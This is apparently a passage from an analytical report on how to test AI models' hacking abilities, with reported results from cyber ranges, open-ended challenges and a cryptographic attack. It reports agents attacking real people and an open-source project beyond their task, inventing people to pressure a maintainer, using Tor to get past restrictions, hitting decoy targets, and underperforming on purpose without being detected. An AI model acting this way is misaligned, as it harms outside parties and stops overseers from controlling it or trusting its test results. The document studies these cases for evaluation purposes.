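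In this invented example, two models have each performed 60 of the 227 enterprise techniques, and each gets 50 runs before the change and 50 after it:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Technique coverage | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Successes on the unchanged network | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Runs that hit the block | 40 | 40 |
| Blocked runs that then succeeded | 10 | 30 |
| Recovery rate | 25% | 75% |
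| Typical time lost when it recovered | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Typical number of alarms when it recovered | 2 | 14 |

The relative gap between the models grows when a network has several defences. If an attack has to get past three independent blocks of this kind, Model A succeeds 1.6% of the time (0.25³) and Model B 42% of the time (0.75³).

Model B is much more dangerous to a company where nobody answers alarms at the weekend. But a security team that responds within an hour would stop many of Model B's recoveries and might miss Model A's. Model A's shorter delay may also make it look more adaptable than it is, since it may recover only when the other route is obvious.

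Forty blocked runs per model are enough to distinguish the two models' recovery rates, which have 95% confidence intervals of about 14–40% and 60–86%. With only eight runs per model, the same rates (2 of 8 and 6 of 8) would have overlapping intervals of about 7–59% and 41–93%.

### Booz Allen's model factory

Booz Allen, an American consulting company and defence contractor, reported tests with some of these features in October 2026. It put leading AI models into an isolated laboratory network in Virginia that imitated a manufacturing plant. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. (OT is operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.) The testers told the models which network address ranges to work in but gave them no code, engineering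 documents or guidance on industrial systems.

In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios. In the last scenario, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

Firewalls, barriers between parts of the network and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in another run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Pogorelec reports that the models often switched methods or found another route. One model altered the wrong version of the operators' display, saw that the screens hadn't changed, then found a version it could edit and took over the control-room display. It was recovering from its own mistake rather than from a defence, but both require the model to notice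 that an action has failed.

In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. A security team that took half an hour to look at an alarm would have been too late to keep it out of that network. That time doesn't include causing physical damage, because the rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before causing any physical effects.

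The plant was new to the models, but most of its weaknesses were ordinary. The models relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The tests are therefore better evidence that models can navigate an unfamiliar site than that they can defeat a novel defence. The eight successes also don't establish a recovery rate of 100%, which would require counting every run in which a defence stopped a model, including any that ended at that point.

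Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems, and alarming findings help sell such assessments. An outside laboratory should repeat the tests and publish the failures as well as the successes, though Booz Allen's interest is no reason to doubt that the tests happened as described.

### Defenders who respond

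A security team can change the network during an attack, while a firewall mostly works as its owner set it up. AISI's The Last Ones and its harder range, Zero Energy, don't include such changes.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested an AI attacker in simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% in the undefended scenarios and from 0% to 55% in the defended ones. In a military intelligence scenario, it took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when an AI agent defended them. On a simulated company network, a defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

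These effects are large, but they don't all concern adaptation. The defenders also strengthened the machines' settings, which may have closed some routes altogether. If an attacker failed because no route remained, that doesn't show that it adapts badly. To rule this out, the researchers would need to check whether an expert could still have got in.

One defender, a small model that companies can run on their own computers, detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than the leading model did. But it did not replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An alarm count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the defender did about the alarms. The researchers work for Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, and CYBER RANGES sells the kind of exercise that the study recommends.

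*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems in eight simulated company networks, some of which had antivirus software or honeypots (decoy machines meant to attract intruders). The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working through the Codex agent, completed 31.7% of the tasks that began after a break-in, and 46.3% when given more specific hints.

Systems in these tests altered their malicious code to get past defences on individual machines, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signals. This may be because an attacker can usually tell when antivirus software has stopped a program and try again, while triggering a honeypot looks like progress. A model could recover from nearly every block and still trigger every honeypot, so testers should count triggered honeypots separately from blocked runs.

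Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models against a live, defended Windows network. It measured their progress from system logs and intrusion sensors rather than from what the models claimed. About two thirds reliably got in from outside without a password, but only Claude Mythos reliably went on to take full control.

The company also reports that deception and other active defences cut AI attackers' success by more than 95%. It does not explain the method or give the success rate without these defences. A fall from 80% to 4% would matter far more than one from 2% to 0.1%. Booz Allen (2026) announced the study in a press release on 2 September alongside a new product for defending against AI attackers, so this figure particularly needs independent confirmation.

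Refusals can also distort such tests. When Booz Allen told the models to avoid detection, OpenAI's general model refused, but a version tuned for security work accepted the same task.

### What CyScenarioBench adds

To build *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular studies real incidents, maps the choices the attackers faced and designs new simulated networks around similar choices. It keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have memorised them. A model has to choose between several possible routes, keep track of which passwords open which machines and recover from its own errors. Monitoring tools react to what it does. Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how suspicious they are, so a model may need to change its story when its first attempt fails.

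Irregular also gives models shorter tasks that each test a single skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes work done with OpenAI, compares two of OpenAI's models on both:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
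| Short tasks: evading defences | 51% | 52% |

Average success on the long scenarios more than doubled, while two of the three kinds of short task had little room left for improvement. Success on the network tasks rose by 6 percentage points, so someone who looked only at those tasks could have concluded that little had changed.

The evasion score hardly changed, so GPT-6 Astra's gains on the long scenarios probably came more from planning, keeping track of the operation and recovering from errors than from better hiding. This reading is tentative because there were only 22 short tasks across all three areas. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

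The 59% includes both runs in which the model hit an obstacle and recovered and any in which it made no mistakes and met no resistance, so it is not a recovery rate. GPT-6 Astra could have improved by recovering more often or by needing to recover less often. Irregular records wrong turns and dead ends, which should make it possible to work out how much each contributed, although the company calls its measurement of accumulating errors coarse.

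GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, so the one-success rule would have given it 90%.

Testing a model on single tasks hides its failures to combine them, which makes the model look more capable than it is. Irregular cites these hidden failures as a reason that such tests underestimate the danger, which seems backwards. Single-task tests can underestimate progress, however, as the table shows.

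### When a model leaves the task

Test designers decide in advance which behaviour to look for. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's evaluations did something its designers had not expected.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted one of two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

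In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

A tester who labelled the ranges beforehand would have listed the techniques needed to solve them, with no reason to include an attack on an outside software project. ATT&CK has an entry for supply-chain attacks, so it could describe this behaviour. The mistake would be to fix the labels before the runs and not check the logs afterwards. AISI discovered the problem when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

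The incident is strong evidence that the agents would leave their task, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat defences. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. They did not break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. They also did not get past the most important defence they met, a careful human reviewer. One agent did use Tor to get around some restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, which is slight evidence of an ability to defeat defences.

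Even the evidence about willingness needs careful interpretation. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Other agents went beyond their limits even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI is not sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

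Mythos 5 behaved this way in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These are not reliable estimates of how often each model would do so, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left.

The incident is a warning for anyone measuring recovery rates, because blocking the expected route can create similar conditions. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and transgressive solutions. It now plans to restrict internet access, watch runs as they happen and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. Testers can build a simulated internet for a model to attack if they want to see whether it would look for help outside the target network.

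The results should then report recoveries within the permitted network separately from those that involved attacking something outside it. If 6 of Model B's 30 recoveries had been of the second kind, its recovery rate within the network would be 24 out of 40, or 60%, and it would have gone outside the network in at least 15% of blocked runs. A company deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised should worry most about the 15%. The original 75% may be a better estimate of what a criminal could do with the model, since a criminal would not care which network the model attacked.

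## Testing whether a model can discover new attack methods

When testers block a model's usual route, they first check that an expert can find another, so someone already knows a solution. Testing for discovery means working without a known solution, so in an open-ended test the testers set a goal but plant no route to it. The model succeeds only if it finds one itself.

A planted weakness can still test some of the skills that discovery requires. If a tester hides a bug in a new program, the model has to find it without having read about it, much as it would have to find a zero-day. But a model that is being tested can guess that there is a bug to find. People also tend to plant the kinds of bugs they already know, so a model that finds every planted bug might still be unable to find a kind the testers had never thought of.

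Failure in an open-ended test is hard to interpret. If no model gets in, the models may be too weak or there may be no way in. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by including software with a flaw that became public only after the models' training ended. They then know that at least one way in exists, without having planted it themselves.

### Running an open-ended test

The goal should be something a tester can check and a model cannot fake, such as reading a secret that exists only on the best-protected machine. A model's own report of success isn't enough. For example, Claude told GTG-1002's operators that it had found passwords, but they didn't work.

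Before the model starts, experts should try to break in, and the testers should close any routes the experts find and record how long the search took. A route that a strong team missed in 200 hours is much better evidence of discovery than one that nobody had looked for. The search can also expose mistakes in the set-up before they affect the result.

The prompt should give the model the goal and as little else as possible, because a person who adds hints can end up doing much of the discovery. Suppose a network has 50 services and the model needs two hours to examine each one properly. Searching them all would take 100 hours, but a prompt that named the right five would cut that to 10.

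After a success, the testers need to find out how the model did it, ideally by repeating the attack on a fresh copy of the system. A tester who checks only whether the model reached its goal could mistake a shortcut for a new attack on the intended target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes shortcuts of this kind. Agents taking ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, had compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

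The last step is to check whether the method was already public. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, that had become public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on the newer set. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

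During that second test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two flaws that were not on the list. OpenAI describes them as zero-days and was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Asking maintainers helps check whether a flaw is new, because they may have received a private report of it that no database lists yet.

### The Zero Energy range

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a large open-ended test. The test aimed to see whether a model could find and exploit a path through a company network where nobody had deliberately left one (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Its range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

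AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The designers also did threat modelling, working through what an attacker might want and how they might try to get it. These checks make an obvious oversight less likely, but they don't replace a long attempt by skilled people to break in.

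*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network from AISI's technical report. The network has three separate Windows domains for the company's ordinary business, network management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The machines run security software and sign or encrypt their internal traffic.

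Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove this by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI told it only this objective. It had no internet access, so it could not look anything up.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
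|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones, a much easier range.

For this question, how the models got in matters more than how often they succeeded. AISI found that they designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built and repaired tools. The work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of Windows and close analysis of how the machines communicated. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

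AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Some news reports compared the five months spent building the test with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra took in its fastest run. Thesis9 points out that this compares making a test with passing it, and that the five months don't show how long a human attacker would need.

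### What twelve successes can establish

GPT-6.2 Astra might not succeed every time, even on this range. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate *r* at which twelve successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*r*¹² = 0.025, so *r* = 0.735

The true rate could therefore be as low as about 74%. GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes give a lower bound of 72%. The success rates don't distinguish the two models, but the newer model's median run took just over a third as long as the older model's.

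All of these runs took place on one network, which is a bigger limitation. If Zero Energy contained one unusual mistake, a model could exploit it twelve times out of twelve and fail everywhere else. Even if Zero Energy were a random pick from all networks with similar defences, the same calculation for one success in one network would give a lower limit of 2.5% for the share of those networks that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat, so it could beat nearly all of them or only a few.

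A fault in the Zero Energy range's router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services, including the servers that control logins, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. AISI says the models effectively started with a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can go from a foothold to full control, but much weaker evidence that they can gain the foothold. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

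The router error weakened defences that AISI had meant the models to face, so nobody knows how the models would have done against the network as designed. It is still fair to credit them for exploiting the error, since real networks have faulty routers too and an open-ended test should reward exploiting errors its designers missed.

AISI also switched off two related Windows protections, virtualization-based security and Credential Guard, because they did not work well inside the simulation. Credential Guard isolates certain login secrets from the rest of the computer, though it doesn't protect every place where Windows keeps them. The models' goal was to recover a login secret, so switching it off may have made the task easier. The systems had also last been updated some time before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so some of the flaws in the range could have been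 public by then, even if the designers didn't know they were there.

Automated security software was running while the models worked, but no person or AI agent investigated alarms or responded to them. A typical run took 15.4 hours, longer than the real intrusions in which attackers using agent frameworks took control within three hours. A security team that investigated alarms the same day would have had a reasonable chance of interrupting a run, especially since experimenting on unfamiliar services tends to produce errors that defenders can notice.

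The models' safeguards were also off. That was the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but it makes the result a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk security work than the version AISI tested had.

Other features of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". The range's small size could have made the test harder or easier, because the lack of cloud services and real users gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

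### FrontierCyber and real software

A range simulates a company, even when its builders avoid planting an attack route. Irregular's FrontierCyber instead uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a security objective that the testers can verify, with no planted flaw or set path. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, while others let it exploit a known one in a realistic configuration, so the score doesn't measure how many new flaws the model found.

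GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular breaks down the results by how hard it expected the challenges to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Apart from the Elite group, Irregular's predictions did not correctly order the challenges by difficulty for these models. A model that struggles with Medium tasks may therefore not be far from solving Hard ones.

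The discoveries are more informative than the percentages. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database that let it run its own commands on the server. It also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. The sandbox stops a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer, so with it on, an attacker would need a second flaw to do much with the first. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

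Irregular was reporting all of these flaws to those responsible for the products. It withheld the technical details because some devices might still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't yet check how original each discovery was. But finding flaws in current releases of widely used products is stronger evidence than success on a range, because any weakness in the product existed before the test began.

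### Would Sol's earlier scores have predicted these results?

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out within about two months of each other. One failed every time on Zero Energy, and the other succeeded in every completed run. If tests with known solutions predict discovery, those tests should have shown a large gap between the two models.

Irregular's short tasks and CyScenarioBench are tests of this kind. The table sets those scores beside the results of the two open-ended tests:

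| Test | Route | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short network attacks | Narrow task set by testers | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | Narrow task set by testers | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | Several routes designed in | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | None planted | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy | None planted | 0% | 100% |

Sol's 94% average success rate on short network attacks would not have suggested that it would fail every attempt to take over a network. A coverage score would have given even less warning. It counts a task as covered if the model solves it at least once, so it can't be lower than the average success rate. Sol would have scored between 94% and 100% on the short network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

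CyScenarioBench was a better predictor. Sol's score of 27% suggested serious trouble with long attacks, and GPT-6 Astra's 59% suggested a big improvement. But 59% gave little reason to expect that Astra would succeed in all eleven attempts on a hardened network with no planted route. The models' FrontierCyber scores, which come from open-ended challenges, differ by a similar ratio and didn't predict the size of the jump either.

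Every test ranked the two models correctly, but this is weak evidence that the tests are predictive. A coin toss would rank two models correctly half the time, and assuming that the newer model was better would also have worked. Irregular's and AISI's tests also differ in other ways besides whether they contain a planted route. A cleaner comparison would test both models on a version of Zero Energy with a planted route and then on the same version without it, keeping the machines, time limits and scaffolding the same.

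The jump from no success to near-certain success doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6 Astra has an ability Sol lacks entirely. The chance of failure compounds over a chain of discoveries, just as it does over a chain of techniques. If taking over Zero Energy requires six discoveries, a model with a 50% chance of making each one would succeed in 1.6% of its runs, while a model with a 95% chance would succeed in 74%. Sol had already solved 34 challenges on FrontierCyber, and AISI says it might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

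A zero on an open-ended test can therefore be as misleading as 94% on an easy one. Someone who tested only Sol on Zero Energy in August could have concluded that the danger was a long way off, and been wrong within weeks. It would help to report how far each failed run got, which obstacles stopped it and whether a larger budget changed anything, because the forecast for a model that solves five of the six problems should differ from the forecast for one that never solves the first.

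Testers also need to check whether a model that fails a test was trying to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Nothing suggests that Sol did this on Zero Energy. But as models improve, testers will need evidence that a model tried, such as logs of its approaches, before they treat a failure as a sign of inability.

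### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra could produce new attacks. OpenAI's rules rate a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

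In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first Critical model. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, so the rating had disadvantages for the company, though it also advertised the model's capabilities.

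Some of the evidence came from expert-led security assessments. In one, Astra built a complete chain of exploits against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web page, the chain escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In another, Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

The browser result goes further than Irregular's, where the sandbox was off, but it is less clear how much credit the model deserves. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes Astra's discoveries in browsers and operating systems as autonomous, while OpenAI describes the assessments as "expert-led". The model would deserve most of the credit if the experts only chose the target and checked the result, but less if they told it which part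 of the browser to examine or which failed idea to try again. To support the first condition, which rules out human intervention, the assessors would need to list every instruction they gave after the work began.

Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition, since the models received only a goal and worked alone. AISI says its results support the Critical rating on this point. Irregular's findings count against that rating, because Astra failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the Elite challenges.

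Much of this disagreement is probably about what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, as a careful company might, but it also had missing updates, a faulty router and two important protections switched off. A single product that specialists have spent years securing may have far fewer weaknesses to exploit. The evidence supports the claim that Astra can attack some well-protected systems in ways nobody planned for, but it doesn't yet show that Astra can do so against the best-protected ones.

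"Novel" is also open to interpretation. An attack that combines only known techniques, but in an unreported way, could count as a novel strategy under OpenAI's wording.

### The attack on HAWK

A discovery in cryptography avoids some of these doubts because experts had searched for weaknesses for years and the result could be checked mathematically. HAWK is a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who produced a file or message, and it was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

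Halving a scheme's strength makes it far more than twice as easy to break, because cryptographers measure strength in bits and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At 64 bits it takes about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review. That review served as the expert search in an open-ended test, and it lasted much longer than any search an evaluator could run. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

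The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, nearly 600 times GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. An evaluator who stopped after spending a few hundred dollars would probably have recorded a failure. Budgets matter in every test of AI agents, but especially here, because nobody knows beforehand how much work a discovery will take.

### How new were the discoveries?

Most of these discoveries were new flaws or new combinations, not new techniques. The labels below are the ones an analyst would probably choose from ATT&CK:

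| Discovery | What was new | Likely ATT&CK label |
|---|---|---|
| Database flaw (FrontierCyber) | Flaw | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| JavaScript engine flaw (FrontierCyber) | Flaw | Exploitation for Client Execution |
| Changing text messages (FrontierCyber) | Flaw | SMS Control, in the mobile section |
| Browser chain (OpenAI) | Flaws and their combination | Exploitation for Client Execution, among others |
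| Operating-system chain (OpenAI) | Flaws and their combination | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
| Route through Zero Energy (AISI) | Combination, probably procedures, possibly a technique | OS Credential Dumping for the last step |
| Attack on HAWK (Anthropic) | Flaw, possibly a technique | None for the mathematics |

Zero Energy is the hardest to classify because a method can be new to a range's designers but already known to others. Zorz writes that the models devised new techniques, and AISI contrasts their original research with simply applying known methods. But the models might have worked out for themselves something that a researcher had described in an obscure talk years earlier. That would still be impressive reasoning, since they had no internet access, but the technique would not be new. Specialists would have to compare each method with published research to find out.

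HAWK raises a similar problem in cryptanalysis, a field that ATT&CK hardly describes. The weakness was new, but the method was new only if cryptographers had not already used the same mathematics against other schemes. ATT&CK has entries for what an attacker might do with a forged signature, such as passing off malicious software as a trusted company's product, but not for finding the mathematical shortcut that makes the forgery possible. A model could therefore become very good at breaking signature schemes without covering any more ATT&CK techniques.

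## Testing the prediction and reporting coverage honestly

Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, are too few to show whether technique coverage predicts the ability to find new attacks. A study that could settle the question would test many models on ATT&CK techniques, on general tasks unrelated to security, and on open-ended attacks against systems with no planted route. The researchers would then check whether knowing a model's coverage as well as its general ability predicts its open-ended results better than knowing its general ability alone.

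The researchers should give every model the same scaffolding and token limit and switch off its safeguards. Whoever judges whether an attack was new shouldn't know the model's ATT&CK coverage. The tests of general ability should exclude hacking, because otherwise adjusting for general ability would remove part of the skill the researchers want to study.

### Allowing for general ability

Call a model's coverage C, its general ability G and its score on the open-ended tests N, for novelty. A partial correlation estimates how closely C and N move together among models with the same G:

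r(CN, given G) = (r_CN − r_CG × r_NG) ÷ √((1 − r_CG²) × (1 − r_NG²))

The product r_CG × r_NG is the correlation between coverage and novelty that general ability would produce on its own. The formula subtracts this product and rescales the remainder to between −1 and 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that coverage and novelty correlate at 0.6, coverage and general ability at 0.8, and novelty and general ability at 0.7. Then

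(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) ÷ √((1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.49)) = 0.04 ÷ 0.43 = 0.09

Coverage has a correlation of 0.6 with novelty scores, so it explains 36% of their variation. General ability alone explains 49%, and adding coverage raises that only to 49.4%. An evaluator who already had the general scores could skip the coverage tests and forecast novelty almost as well.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the correlations. If coverage and novelty correlated at 0.7 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.33, and coverage would probably be worth collecting. The researchers should therefore decide, before they see the data, how large a partial correlation would persuade them to collect coverage.

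Poor measurement of general ability can make coverage look more useful than it is. Suppose coverage and novelty are related only through general ability, whose true correlations with them are 0.8 and 0.7, as before, but only 70% of the variation in the general ability scores reflects real differences between models. The formula then gives a partial correlation of 0.28, although the true value is zero. Averaging many varied tests of general ability would reduce this error.

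### Ceilings, small samples and related models

If nearly every model in the study performs 95–100% of the techniques, the remaining differences in coverage are mostly luck, so the partial correlation will be close to zero even if the skills behind coverage matter a great deal. Recording how often each model succeeds at a technique, instead of whether it ever does, would reveal larger differences between them.

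Open-ended tests can have the same problem at both ends of the scale. Sol scored 0% on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so the test can't distinguish Sol from a weaker model or Astra from a stronger one. The researchers would need many targets of varying difficulty and a record of how far each failed run got.

The researchers would also need many models. With 20, the 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.09 runs from −0.38 to 0.53, so coverage could be useless or quite informative. With 40, it runs from −0.23 to 0.40, which at least rules out a strong relationship. They would need about 86 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3.

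Those figures assume that the models are unrelated, but versions of Claude or GPT share training data and methods, so they tend to have the same strengths. Suppose the study has 24 models in four families of six. If two models from one family correlate at 0.8 on coverage and at 0.8 on novelty, even after allowing for general ability, the 24 models provide about as much information as six unrelated ones:

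24 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 5.7

One check is to fit the forecast on all the families but one and test it on the family left out, as Gevers and Daelemans did with language tests. Another is to compare successive versions within a family. If coverage matters, the versions with the biggest gains in coverage should improve more on the open-ended tests than would be expected from their general scores.

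### Using later versions of ATT&CK

The researchers could also test the prediction by scoring models on an old version of ATT&CK and then testing them on behaviour that MITRE first recorded in a later version. This proposal has several pitfalls, but it would avoid the need to invent new attack methods.

MITRE's *Version History* links to preserved copies of old versions and gives the dates each was current. MITRE counts 203 enterprise techniques and 453 sub-techniques in version 16, from October 2024. Version 20 has 50 more techniques and sub-techniques combined. The researchers could measure coverage of version 16, pick out behaviour that appears only in versions 17 to 20, and check whether the version 16 scores help predict which models can produce that behaviour.

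To test discovery, the researchers should give the model only a goal in the later tests, because a model that carries out the new technique from a description has shown only that it can follow instructions. The test system should be one where the newer technique works and the older ones don't. If the model gets in by some other route, the researchers should record that as a separate kind of success.

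A model may have read about a technique long before MITRE listed it. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives seven sources for version 19's entry on invisible text characters. They date from January to December 2025, so a model whose training data ended that December could have read all of them. The researchers should date each behaviour by its earliest public description and test only models trained before that date, without internet access. Open-weight models suit this well because anyone can keep an old copy unchanged.

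**Relabelled entries.** In version 19, MITRE not only split Defense Evasion but also gave the industrial section its first sub-techniques. Nine of these 18 sub-techniques replaced existing entries. Default Credentials, for example, became a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. In version 20, MITRE restored a mobile technique, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, that was last seen in version 11. Someone comparing only versions 19 and 20 would take it for an addition.

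Social Engineering was also added in version 19, but the behaviour it describes is older than ATT&CK itself, so a model's success at it would be no evidence that the model can anticipate new methods.

Few entries may pass these checks. Suppose 80 entries look new, but 40 turn out to be relabelled and another 30 describe behaviour that was public before the models' training ended. Of the remaining ten, a cyber range might support six. With only six tests, one extra success raises a model's score by 17 percentage points. MITRE publishes a major version about every six months, so the researchers might have to combine several years of releases to get enough tests.

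Even a positive result would apply only to the kinds of behaviour that MITRE lists, not to new flaws or gains in speed and scale. It would still be better evidence than exists now, because the test could have shown that the old scores were not predictive.

### Labelling what the model did

Until someone runs such studies, evaluators can at least report coverage without suggesting more than they measured. They should first state the catalogue version, the section and the level at which they counted. They should also state how many techniques they tested and how many their range could support, since an untested technique is different from one the model failed.

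The labels should come from run logs as well as task descriptions, because a model may not do what the designers expected. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 capture-the-flag challenges. The team built a tool, CTF-ABACUS, to reconstruct each run from its log.

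The tool puts the agent's actions in order, pairs each action with the system's response, and labels the action with an attack stage and a technique. It then finds the first action that exploited the target and the flag's first appearance. A solution counts as genuine if the flag came from the target after the exploit. Two AI models from different companies judged every run separately. When security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs, they agreed with 93.5% of the tool's "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of its verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated an exploit.

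Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% followed an attack the agent had carried out. Human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% showed no evidence of either, usually because the challenge had left the flag exposed.

In one unsupported case, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the website it was supposed to attack. It found the organisers' published solution on GitHub and took the flag from there. An evaluator who labelled the challenge beforehand would have credited the model with an attack technique it never used.

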